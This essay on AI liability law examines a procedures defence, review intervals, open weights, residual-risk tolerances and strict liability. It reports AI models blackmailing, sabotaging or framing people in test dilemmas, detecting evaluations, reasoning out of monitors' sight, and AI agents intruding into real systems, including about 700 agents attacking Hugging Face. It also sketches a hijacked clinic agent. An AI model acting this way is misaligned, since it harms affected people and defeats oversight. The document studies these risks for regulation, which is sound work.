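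A patient whose operation is cancelled because an AI agent corrupted a blood bank's records suffers just as much if the developer has eight employees as if it has thousands. Negligence law generally does not lower the standard of care to suit the defendant's circumstances. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver who had injured her instructor to the standard of a competent driver. Learned Hand's formula for negligence likewise does not include the defendant's wealth.

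Small firms have a good argument for lighter procedures when their size makes harm less likely. Suppose one use in ten million leads to a serious incident. A company whose model handles ten billion uses a year should expect about 1,000 incidents a year, while one whose model handles a million should expect one every ten years. The bigger company has reason to spend far more on monitoring. But this argument depends on how widely people use the model, so it doesn't help a small firm that publishes the weights of a dangerous model or lets an agent act freely on the internet, because a single failure in either case could be catastrophic.

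California's exemption might not last. The state's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

### A fixed minimum above a danger level

A better rule would set a minimum for every model above a certain level of danger, whoever makes it, and let the company's size affect only what it must do beyond that. For a model that can break into well-defended networks, the minimum might be:

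- tests of its dangerous abilities before anyone uses it, including staff
- an isolated environment for those tests, which someone has tried to break out of
- monitoring whenever the model can act on outside systems
- a named person with the power to stop it at any hour
- logs that would let an investigator reconstruct what it did.

The small lab would have to meet all five requirements, but it could hire a contractor to do the monitoring. The giant lab would have to do more, such as searching for kinds of risk that nobody has yet described and sharing what it learns. A jury could consider a company's resources when deciding whether it should have done more than the minimum, but limited resources would not excuse doing less.

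The danger level should depend on what the model can do. Training compute would be one reason to test a model, and similarity to a known dangerous model could be another. If a new model matches the general ability of a model whose developer already treats it as dangerous, the new developer should either adopt the minimum procedures or produce evidence that its model is safer. This would cover a small lab even if it trained its model efficiently. A further rule would require anyone who weakens the safeguards of a model above the danger level to meet the minimum for the new version.

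Some small firms could not afford the required procedures and would have to stop building or modifying such models. The reduced competition would be a loss, and the largest developers would have an interest in arguing for a costly minimum. A government worried about this could offer small developers free testing or shared monitoring. The public would then pay openly to preserve competition, instead of leaving the cost to people injured by badly controlled models.

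## Keeping the test current as capabilities change

Precautions that protect the public today may be too weak within six months because the developer has given its model new tools or attackers have better AI. A court hearing the procedures defence therefore needs to know the date as of which it should judge the precautions, and legislators need a way to keep the expected precautions up to date.

### Which date counts

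A developer makes important choices when it trains a model, first uses it internally and releases it, and on every day it keeps the model running. Under the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a company must prove that it had reasonable procedures at the time of the fraud. For an AI harm offence, the equivalent time would be when the harm occurred.

Whether a developer's procedures were adequate can depend on the date at which a court assesses them. Suppose a developer tests a model carefully and releases it in January. In March, customers report that the model has emailed their passwords to strangers, and nobody at the company responds. In April, a thief uses one of those passwords to empty a charity's bank account. The procedures were adequate at release, but by April they no longer were, because nobody had acted on the customers' reports.

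Another developer might train a model without any tests, then test it thoroughly and add monitoring before anyone uses it. If the model still causes harm, a court that looked at the training stage would convict the developer for a lapse it had already corrected. But if the court looked only at release, it would miss incidents during testing, such as the July 2026 intrusions.

The jury should usually judge a company's precautions as they stood at the moment of harm, because that is when the victim needed them to work. But it should consider only what the company knew, or should have known, by then.

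Some incidents last for days. The 2023 Act treats a fraud that runs from one financial year into the next as committed on its last day. If drafters also dated an AI agent's week-long intrusion to its last day, the jury could consider warnings that arrived after the intrusion began. That would be fair for damage the company could still have stopped, but not for damage done on the first day.

### Two-year reviews and the pace of AI

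Companies typically repeat their fraud risk assessments every two years, according to the UK government's *Guidance for the offence of failure to prevent fraud*. (Another paragraph gives the interval as "annually or bi-annually", and "bi-annually" can mean either twice a year or every two years.) Each company chooses its own interval and should consider whether outside events call for an earlier review. If a company has not reviewed its assessment, a court may decide that it did not have reasonable procedures.

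A two-year interval may be short enough for fraud, since the ways that staff falsify invoices change fairly slowly, but AI changes much faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024.

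The government published its fraud guidance on 6 November 2024, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Bedford Row. The best score on the index was then about 137. Two years later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A developer that assessed its risks when the guidance came out and did not reassess them for two years would have missed a rise of about 37 points.

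The pace can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress became 90% faster in April 2024, so a review interval that suited the previous two years would soon have been too long.

The index measures general ability rather than danger, so a model could gain ten points by improving at mathematics without becoming any better at hacking. A high score does not guarantee good work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A rising score is a good reason to check whether safeguards still work, but it does not show that they have failed.

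### A safeguard that goes stale in six months

Suppose that on 11 May 2026 a developer releases an agent that manages appointments for medical clinics through the Firefox browser. An attacker could take control of the agent by luring it to a web page that exploits a flaw in the browser, so the developer installs every browser update on the day it comes out. This precaution is reasonable if, in May, a skilled team needs several weeks to turn a newly written fix into a working attack and the update usually comes out before they finish.

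On 11 November, Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 has built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. Anyone can download this model. Installing updates promptly is no longer enough, because an attack can be ready before the update is. On 25 November a criminal uses this method to take over the agent and cancel hundreds of appointments, and a patient who misses urgent treatment dies.

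The report and its date are real, but the rest of the example is imaginary. The developer took the same precaution in November as in May, so the jury would have to decide when the developer should have realised that the precaution was no longer enough.

The developer might have had some warning as early as May. According to the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), models that anyone can download trailed the leading private ones by less than a year. If a leading private model could already build such attacks in May, the developer should have expected criminals to have a free equivalent within about a year and started planning for it.

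By 11 November the developer had little excuse for not knowing about the result, because it was public and concerned the browser its product depended on. The developer would still have needed time to respond. Moving the agent to a safer browser might take eight weeks, but requiring clinic staff to approve each cancellation might take only a day. If the attack had come on 12 November, the developer would have had a fair defence. By 25 November it had done nothing for two weeks, so the defence should probably fail.

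A developer should not be able to avoid liability by failing to look for new risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, suggests sources to watch, including incident databases, public forums and records of known malware. The developer also could not rely indefinitely on good test results from May. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that tests before release have become less reliable, partly because models more often detect that they are being tested. A developer that knows this has a reason to keep checking its models after release.

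### Four ways to keep precautions up to date

Legislators could require reviews at fixed intervals or after particular events, make developers follow the state of the art, or amend an official code quickly. The table shows how long comparable steps take under the UK's fraud offence and the EU Code. The last column assumes that the best index score keeps rising by 14 points a year.

| Method | Existing example | Time | Rise in best score |
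|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | UK fraud risk assessment | Typically two years | 28 points |
| Calendar review | EU Code: check of a developer's safety framework | 12 months | 14 points |
| Calendar review | EU Code: updated report on a leading model | Six months | 7 points |
| Review after an event | EU Code: first report of a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days after the developer learns of its model's involvement | 0.2 points |
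| State-of-the-art duty | EU Code: safety tests | No fixed time; the duty changes as methods improve | None while anyone amends the rule |
| Writing a code | First UK fraud guidance | Just over a year | About 14 points |
| Writing a code | First EU Code | Nine months | About 11 points |

**Calendar reviews** are easy to enforce because it is clear whether a developer finished its review on time. They work badly when something changes just after a review. In the clinic example, a six-month review would have fallen on 11 November, the day the Firefox result appeared. If the result had appeared a day later, the next review would have been in May 2027.

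A developer can reduce this problem by preparing for the attackers it expects to face at its next review. The EU Code already requires a safety margin that allows for capability improvements after an assessment. Its six-month rule has exceptions, for instance when the model has not changed or the developer will release a more capable one within a month. The first exception would not suit the clinic example, because the attackers improved while the agent stayed the same.

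**Reviews triggered by an event** deal with this better. Anthropic's policy in November 2025, since replaced, required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for efficiency) or six months of fine-tuning, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The EU Code includes events outside the developer's control, such as an accident or near miss involving a similar model, and requires a developer to write down in advance what would undermine its reasons for thinking the model safe enough.

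The clinic developer could have followed these steps:

1. In May, it records that its precaution depends on browser updates arriving before attackers can exploit the flaws they fix.
2. It names someone to watch for evidence that this has changed.
3. On 11 November, that person sees the Firefox result and has the authority to restrict the agent the same day.
4. Engineers build a safer version, and the company keeps the restriction until they have tested it.

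If the developer deliberately changes its model, the Code requires it to finish the new assessment before it puts the changed version on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a full risk process before any significant update. For other events, the Code sets no fixed deadline and requires only that the developer update its report within a "reasonable amount of time".

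Deadlines that start when a company notices a problem can also reward poor monitoring. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have run until 25 July, nearly two weeks after the intrusion peaked. A statute should count the deadline from when a competent developer would have noticed the problem.

If the event is a test score, the test can go out of date. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to become saturated within one to three years, after which the best models all score close to the maximum. A developer that keeps using such a test may see no change in the score even when a new model is much more capable.

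**A duty to follow the state of the art** changes as methods improve, without an amendment to the law. Signatories to the EU Code promise to test their models with methods that are at least state of the art. Under the EU's ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, whether safeguards are good enough already depends partly on the state of the art. If an AI harm offence included a similar duty, the jury would identify the best methods in use on the date of the harm, then decide whether the defendant could have known about them and had time to adopt them.

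This would be unfair if the best method were another company's secret. The duty should therefore cover only methods that a competent developer could have read about, bought or reasonably worked out for itself. As the Code allows, a developer should also be free to use a different method that works at least as well.

**Amending a code quickly** gives companies clearer instructions, but governments have been slow to write even the first versions. The fraud law received royal assent on 26 October 2023 (Graham, Roberts and Sohail, 2024, *Taking Stock Of Changes UK Economic Crime Act Will Bring*), and the guidance followed 377 days later. Companies then had almost ten months before the offence took effect. The minister can revise the guidance at any time after consulting the Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice. Revisions could therefore be quicker, but the minister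 has no deadline for making them. Outdated guidance can mislead prosecutors as well as companies, because prosecutors consider it when deciding whether to bring charges.

The EU published its Code on 10 July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), and enforcement began in August 2026. Between those dates, the best index score rose from about 148 to 162. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

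The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter expected some of the EU's rules to age quickly. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years. They recommended regular updates, perhaps every two years, and emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases.

An AI harm offence should rely mainly on reviews triggered by events, with a review at least every six months in case the developer misses something. A government could use emergency amendments to address specific dangers, such as a newly discovered way to disable a common safeguard, without rewriting the whole code.

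### Whether companies can know what the law requires

A company should be able to find out what the criminal law requires before it acts. Otherwise, a conviction may punish it for failing to predict a rule. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects this principle, which lawyers call legal certainty.

Slaughter and May's *Countdown to compliance* notes that the official guidance on fraud gives companies no straightforward blueprint, so they already face some uncertainty. An AI developer would face similar uncertainty about a standard that could change several times a year, and it would have to prove its defence. Some developers might abandon useful products because their lawyers could not tell them which precautions would be enough.

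Supporters of a changing standard can reply that negligence law has always used one. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed by spinal anaesthetic that a hospital gave them in 1947, because disinfectant had seeped into the glass containers through invisible cracks. Doctors did not know of this danger until a textbook described it in 1951, so the English Court of Appeal found that the hospital had not been negligent. A hospital that did the same thing after 1951 would have been negligent. Doctors could learn the new standard from the textbook, much as the clinic developer could have read about the Firefox attacks.

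Criminal law can also use a changing standard. In *R v Misra and Srivastava* (2004), the Court of Appeal upheld the manslaughter convictions of two doctors who had failed to treat a patient's infection properly after knee surgery. It rejected their argument that gross negligence manslaughter was too uncertain to satisfy Article 7. The case gives only limited support to an AI harm offence, because the prosecution had to prove that the doctors' negligence was extremely bad. Under the procedures defence, a company could be convicted because it failed to prove that its precautions were reasonable.

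Even the precautions companies are expected to take against bribery and fraud have changed. Slaughter and May say that how companies manage financial crime has developed significantly over 15 years, including through the growth of compliance as a profession. A company could hardly defend itself today by copying what a typical firm did in 2011.

These examples show that a criminal standard need not stay fixed, but they do not resolve the concern about speed. The doctors in *Roe* worked in a field where an important discovery might take years to become common knowledge, while an AI developer might have only days to respond. Legislators could make this fairer by applying amendments only to later conduct and giving companies a stated period to comply, perhaps 14 days. A company that already knew of a serious danger should not get the extra time. A duty to match methods that other developers keep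 secret would still be open to strong objection.

### Models that nobody can recall

The clinic developer could restrict its agent in a day because it ran the agent on its own computers. If it had published the model's weights, clinics could have run their own copies, and the developer could not have changed those copies. Signatories to the EU Code commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model when necessary to keep its risks acceptable, but a developer cannot recall weights it has already published.

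Before publishing the model, the developer would therefore have needed to test it against the attackers of the time and also consider how people might use it over several years, with better tools and more computing power.

Bengio and colleagues report that developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this. Removing harmful topics from the training data appears to work better. A developer that relied only on unlearning after researchers had shown how easy it is to reverse would have a weak defence.

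A developer could also delay publishing a model's weights. The EU Code suggests keeping them private at first and widening access gradually. A developer could run the model on its own computers for six months, watch how people use and attack it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Researchers and small companies would have to wait longer for the benefits of an open model, so the length of the delay should depend on how much harm the model could do.

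The developer still has duties after publication. If it learns in November that its model can be used in a serious new kind of attack, it can warn users, release a safer version, remove the old download and ask other websites to remove their copies. These steps will not reach every copy, and a jury should not convict the developer over copies it could not reach. But if it leaves the download available and someone takes a copy in December, it should have to justify leaving it available by what it knew in December.

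## Whether any procedures can be adequate when safe behaviour cannot be guaranteed

Better tests, quicker reviews and delayed releases all make an AI model less dangerous, but none of them makes it certain to behave. A sceptic could therefore object to the whole idea of a procedures defence:

1. No known method guarantees that an advanced AI model will behave safely.
2. The harm that such a model could cause is extreme.
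3. Precautions against an extreme harm are adequate only if they rule it out.
4. Therefore no developer's procedures are adequate.

If courts accepted this argument, they would convict every defendant, because none could establish the defence. If they rejected it on the ground that nobody can be expected to do the impossible, they might acquit any developer that had done what the rest of the industry does, even one that ran dangerous models.

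The first premise is true at present, and the second is true of some models. The third is much easier to dispute, but it helps to know first how far the available methods fall short of a guarantee.

### What alignment training can do

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need the good behaviour it learns in some situations to carry over to others.

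Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how far training could reduce misbehaviour, mainly in two of Anthropic's older models. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in fictional dilemmas that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations cut the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI resisted, the rate fell to about 3%, and then to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text.

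The researchers then tried training the model on conversations quite unlike the tests. In these, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. This worked as well as the best earlier method while using about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a separate automated audit. Training on close copies of the test improved the test score but not the results of audits that the training had not targeted. If a developer showed a jury an excellent score obtained that way, it would be very weak evidence that the model behaves safely.

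*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could go through identical alignment training and still adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on earlier. Developers can therefore influence what a model learns from examples of good behaviour, but the examples alone do not determine it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a test held back from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But researchers could already measure all ten faults, which they cannot do for a fault that nobody has noticed.

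In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December 2026 update from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which some methods carried over on some tests, but nobody can yet say in advance how far a method will carry over in a new model. Similarly, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models are fairly well aligned but that he remains very worried about future ones.

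The first premise therefore stands, but it does not mean that all procedures are equally bad. If a developer went on training its models only with bare examples after Kutasov and colleagues had published a method that worked much better, it would have to explain why. A jury can tell better training from worse without believing that either is perfect, but it still has to decide whether the better training was good enough.

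### Why Anthropic's models posed a low risk

In October 2026 METR reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

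The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own account, so it is not a finding that the safeguards failed. The review is more damaging to a future defence than to Anthropic's present position. A model's weakness protects the public, but it is not a precaution that the company took, and the protection disappears as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an article on a security blog, notes that Anthropic kept its "low" rating for the risk from automated research but was less confident in it than before, because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

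Monitoring a model's written reasoning may become less effective over the same period, because models may need to write less of it out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's researchers are working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity instead, but a developer could not defend itself at trial merely by pointing to a method still under development.

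An argument from inability would be especially hard to make after a model had helped somebody cause mass casualties. The developer could hardly tell the jury that the model was incapable of doing so. It could argue only that it had good reason to believe this at the time.

### Adequacy without certainty

Under the third premise, procedures would have to meet a higher standard than the law has ever set. Even for bribery, one failure does not prove that procedures were inadequate. Employers cannot guarantee that their staff will behave, and if adequate procedures had to guarantee safety, hospitals could not perform surgery and airlines could not fly.

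The comparison with employees is imperfect, however. Companies have long experience of how often people take bribes, and one dishonest manager does not usually corrupt hundreds of colleagues at once. Copies of an AI model share the same faults, so many can misbehave at once. In the July 2026 intrusions, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to an independent investigation that Slabe cites. A company that tolerates a small chance of misconduct by one employee cannot assume that the same chance is tolerable for a model running in thousands of copies.

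Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects certainty as the goal. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as writing that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them very small with the right choices. This is a sound reply to the third premise as stated, but a sceptic can repair the premise by asking how small the risk has to be and how anyone would know it was that small.

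### Comparing residual risk with a tolerance

The law could set a risk tolerance, which a court could compare with the residual risk from a model. That risk could be measured as expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity.

Suppose the law allows at most one expected death a year from any one model, and the worst realistic misuse of a particular model would kill 10,000 people. The developer can run the model only if the chance of that misuse is at most one in 10,000 a year. The table gives the expected deaths per year for other estimates.

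| Probability in a year | If 5,000 people would die | If 10,000 would die | If 20,000 would die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 100 | 200 |

Experts whose estimates of the death toll differed by a factor of four would often still agree about whether the model was within the tolerance. But for an event that has never happened, their estimates of the probability could quite possibly differ by a factor of 1,000, which would usually prevent agreement.

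Common, smaller harms are much easier to deal with. If an agent that manages clinic appointments wrongly cancels 100 out of a million, its developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is between 80 and 120 in a million, provided the work stays much the same. The developer can then weigh the harm from those mistakes against the cost of preventing them. It can't estimate the rate of biological attacks this way, because it would have to let many attacks happen first.

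The uncertainty matters even when the experts think the lower estimate is probably right. Suppose they give a 90% chance that the annual probability is one in 100,000, and a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The expected number of deaths is then about ten a year, ten times the tolerance, and 99% of those expected deaths come from the estimate they think is probably wrong. They would need to be more than 99% sure that the higher estimate was wrong for the model to come within the tolerance.

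The reverse burden could confuse a jury here. A company has to prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, and this one could truthfully say that the annual risk was more likely than not one in 100,000. But the jury has to decide whether it was reasonable to run the model when there was a one-in-ten chance that the risk was 1,000 times greater. The standard of proof is how sure jurors must be about facts such as what the experts believed. It does not entitle a company to ignore a danger just because it thinks the danger is less likely than not.

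Hindsight would push the jury the other way. After the disaster, the same arithmetic makes it about 99% likely that the pessimistic estimate was right. The company did not have that evidence beforehand, so the jury should use the 10% probability that its experts gave the estimate at the time, which in this example is still enough to defeat the defence.

Real risk reports give a jury less information. In its August report, Anthropic claims that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" means 0.1% to 5%, and "somewhat likely" means 50% to 80%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the mitigation fails is between 0.02% and 2.5%, a 125-fold range. Other claims in the report would lower both figures, but each adds some uncertainty.

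A jury should be cautious about a company's numerical estimate of the risk of a future incident, because a company can miscount even past incidents. Anthropic's first search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses a fourth, in records that the first search had missed. A stated tolerance would still help, because the prosecution could ask which estimate the company had relied on and why it had dismissed the higher ones.

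### Holding a model back

A developer that cannot show that a model's risk is tolerable can still hold off on training, running or releasing it. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" before training its next models. The main aims were to protect model weights from theft and to improve alignment.

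Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Lotz adds that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

This undermines the claim that the defence must be a licence. A developer could tell a jury that it used every safeguard known to its field, and the prosecutor could reply that it also chose to switch the model on. A developer can wait without any scientific breakthrough. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so waiting is a real competitive disadvantage, but Anthropic judged that it could accept it.

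The delay is a limited precedent because it applied to a model that did not yet exist, while Anthropic's existing models stayed in use. Waiting also reduces the risk only if the company uses the time to improve its safeguards. If the new safeguards are no better in January, the company will only have postponed the danger by six weeks, and a jury would want to know what result it had required before restarting.

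The November delay was also voluntary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a dispute between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin objected that Anthropic's current policy had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The delay is some evidence for Amodei's view, because Anthropic used its flexibility to be more careful than its rules required. But the same flexibility would let it be less careful next time, so a court should look at the decision about the particular model rather than the company's general willingness to wait.

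Amodei also thinks that pausing or halting the advance of AI would be "infeasible and undesirable". Even if he is right, that would be a weak defence for one developer charged over one model, because the court would be asking whether that company could have waited, kept the model on isolated computers or restricted it to a few vetted customers.

A better objection is that holding a model back can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. If the model in the example would help doctors save 200 people a year, ten expected deaths might seem acceptable. A legislature could allow developers to count such benefits. But the people saved and the people killed would be different people, the benefits are often easier to exaggerate than to measure, and the company arguing for the trade-off would be the one that profits from the model. Developers can sometimes avoid the trade-off, for instance by giving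 hospitals a restricted version, in which case the medical benefits do not justify releasing the unrestricted one.

### Strict liability as the rival answer

A legislature could also make developers pay for whatever harm their models cause, instead of defining adequate precautions. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for this in tort, the part of civil law that compensates people for wrongs. As Slabe describes the argument, developing frontier AI is in the same class of dangerous activity as keeping wild animals. Somebody who keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. The reason for this rule is that safety cannot be guaranteed, which is also the sceptic's reason for thinking the procedures defence fails.

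The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that any US state could adopt, would put a similar rule into law. Its findings describe a high risk of grave harm that reasonable care cannot eliminate. A frontier developer would be liable "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent", and could not argue that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The bill covers harm that reaches any of these levels:

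- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness for at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- property damage above $1 billion.

Deaths, injuries and property damage over 12 months count together, so the harm need not come from one disaster. A developer that published a model's weights would also be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that copies or modified versions caused within five years. Companies that only use a model would be exempt from liability under the bill, but not from other laws.

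The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gives several reasons for strict liability in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), and some support it better than others. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence because the evidence is held by a few laboratories. A reverse burden of proof would also address this difficulty, by making the developer produce the evidence. The institute also argues that the public cannot trust these companies to take reasonable care, but that is a reason to punish companies that fail to take it. The reason that requires strict liability is the risk that remains "even with safeguards in place", since a careful company can also cause harm.

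Strict liability has a large practical advantage, because no jury has to decide which precautions were adequate. If a $3 million safeguard would cut a developer's expected liability by $5 million, the developer has a reason to adopt it even if no standard or code mentions it. The developer also has a reason to hold back a model whose expected damage exceeds its expected profit.

The advantage of strict liability shrinks when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected loss to the public is $100 million a year, but the developer can expect to pay at most $5 million. If it considered only its own money, it would refuse to spend $20 million a year on a safeguard that removed the danger. Fines have the same limit. The threat of damages therefore deters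 developers least from causing the largest disasters, for which the case for strict liability is most natural.

The model bill would also leave many smaller cases to existing law. The death of the patient after an agent sent a courier to collect a dialysis machine would fall far below its threshold, so the family would have to bring an ordinary claim. An AI harm offence with a lower threshold could cover that case.

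### What criminal condemnation would add

A civil claim depends on somebody wanting to bring it. After the intrusions, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Slabe considers that choice rational for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry, but points out that damages transfer money between two parties without any declaration that someone did wrong. The model bill partly deals with this by letting a state attorney general sue as well, though only over a catastrophe.

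A conviction would condemn the company publicly. Slabe adds that it could support an order to withdraw a model or withhold one of its capabilities, and that a court could put the company on probation and supervise it while it repairs its compliance programme. Such orders could be more useful than a fine, particularly after a smaller incident that exposed a serious weakness. Regulators can sometimes impose similar restrictions without a conviction, but only the criminal law can add the condemnation.

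Slabe wants to keep the defence because convicting careful companies would weaken that condemnation. Slabe notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to public welfare offences and regulatory crimes with modest penalties, and that it presumes fault is required where penalties and stigma are severe.

Strict criminal liability could also discourage companies from searching for incidents involving their own models. After finding the fourth intrusion, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as severe. If the offence had no defence, such a search could only produce evidence for the prosecution, whereas under the procedures defence it would help to show that the company took care. Strict civil liability creates some of the same reluctance, but less of it, because companies fear paying damages less than being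 convicted.

The two kinds of liability can operate together. A developer could be required to compensate victims however careful it had been, but be convicted only if it could not prove that its procedures were adequate. Under some of the model bill's provisions, however, an attorney general could seek a civil penalty from a company that was not at fault. The penalty could be up to $5 million per violation, with no per-violation cap where critical infrastructure was disrupted. Such a penalty punishes rather than compensates, so the argument for a defence applies to it as well.

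### The version of the argument that survives

Adequacy has never required certainty, so the sceptic is wrong that procedures must guarantee safe behaviour to be adequate. A narrower version of the argument is much harder to answer. Some models may be able to cause harm so great that only a tiny probability of it would be tolerable. Nobody can currently show that the probability is that small for such a model, because alignment training carries over unpredictably to new situations and tests cannot reproduce the disaster. A developer that runs the model therefore cannot prove that its procedures were adequate, however many safeguards it used.

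That conclusion does not cover most AI systems. A developer can measure how often an appointment agent makes mistakes, and can often show that a less capable model could not cause a catastrophe. METR thought that limited capabilities kept the risk from Anthropic's July models low, which suggests that those models were still in this less capable group, although its reviewers were not sure they would have noticed if they were not. The conclusion could also become outdated if better methods let developers put a reliable upper limit on the danger.

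Where the narrower argument does apply, it makes the defence very hard to win but not meaningless, because the company could have kept its procedures adequate by holding the model back until it had better evidence. If it ran the model anyway, a conviction would punish it for that choice, which is fairer than punishing it for bad luck. Drafters could state expressly that, for a model capable of extreme harm, the defence would fail unless the company had evidence, before it ran the model, that the remaining risk was within a stated tolerance. Monitoring and filters would count as part of that evidence, but a company could no longer be acquitted just by showing that it had installed the best ones available.

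## The risk of rewarding documents instead of safety

A developer that has to show it had good evidence before running a model will present most of that evidence in documents. Jurors can read a test report, but they cannot watch how engineers responded to an alert. If courts give credit for documents, companies will learn from earlier cases and from their law firms which documents earn it. They will then put more effort into producing those documents and less into safety work that is hard to show in court.

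In this invented example, a developer has a 5% chance of a serious incident each year and a 60% chance of conviction if one happens. A conviction would cost it $200 million. It can spend $2 million a year on better documents, which don't prevent incidents, or on better monitoring, which cuts the annual chance of an incident to 4%. The table compares a jury that mainly credits documents with one that credits only procedures the developer can show were working.

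| Spending | Chance of an incident | Expected cost of conviction if the jury credits documents | Expected cost if the jury credits working procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | $6.0 million (60% chance of conviction) | $6.0 million (60%) |
| Better documents | 5% | $3.0 million (30%) | $5.5 million (55%) |
| Better monitoring | 4% | $4.4 million (55%) | $1.6 million (20%) |

With the first jury, documents save the company $3 million a year. Monitoring saves $1.6 million, which is less than it costs, so a company that considered only the risk of conviction would not buy it. With the second jury, monitoring saves $4.4 million and documents save only $500,000. Real developers also worry about lawsuits and lost customers, and many of their staff care about safety for its own sake, so the incentive to favour documents would be weaker in practice. But safety work can become a paperwork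 exercise without anyone being dishonest, as it did with the Nimrod safety case, where the people behind it believed the aircraft was safe.

### Symbolic and cosmetic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar process in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left employers unsure what they had to do to comply. Many adopted visible measures such as written policies, equal opportunity offices and complaints procedures. Edelman called this symbolic compliance, because the measures signalled respect for the law whether or not managers treated anyone differently. Employers copied each other until the measures became normal. Judges then began to accept them as evidence of compliance, so employers had in effect helped to set the standard that courts applied to them.

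Edelman and four colleagues tested this account in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer from the existence of such measures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the employee had little clout, or when the case depended on features of the organisation that nobody could observe directly. An AI developer's safety culture is also hard to observe directly. The study does not show how many of the employers had discriminated, and it covered judges' decisions, so juries may behave differently.

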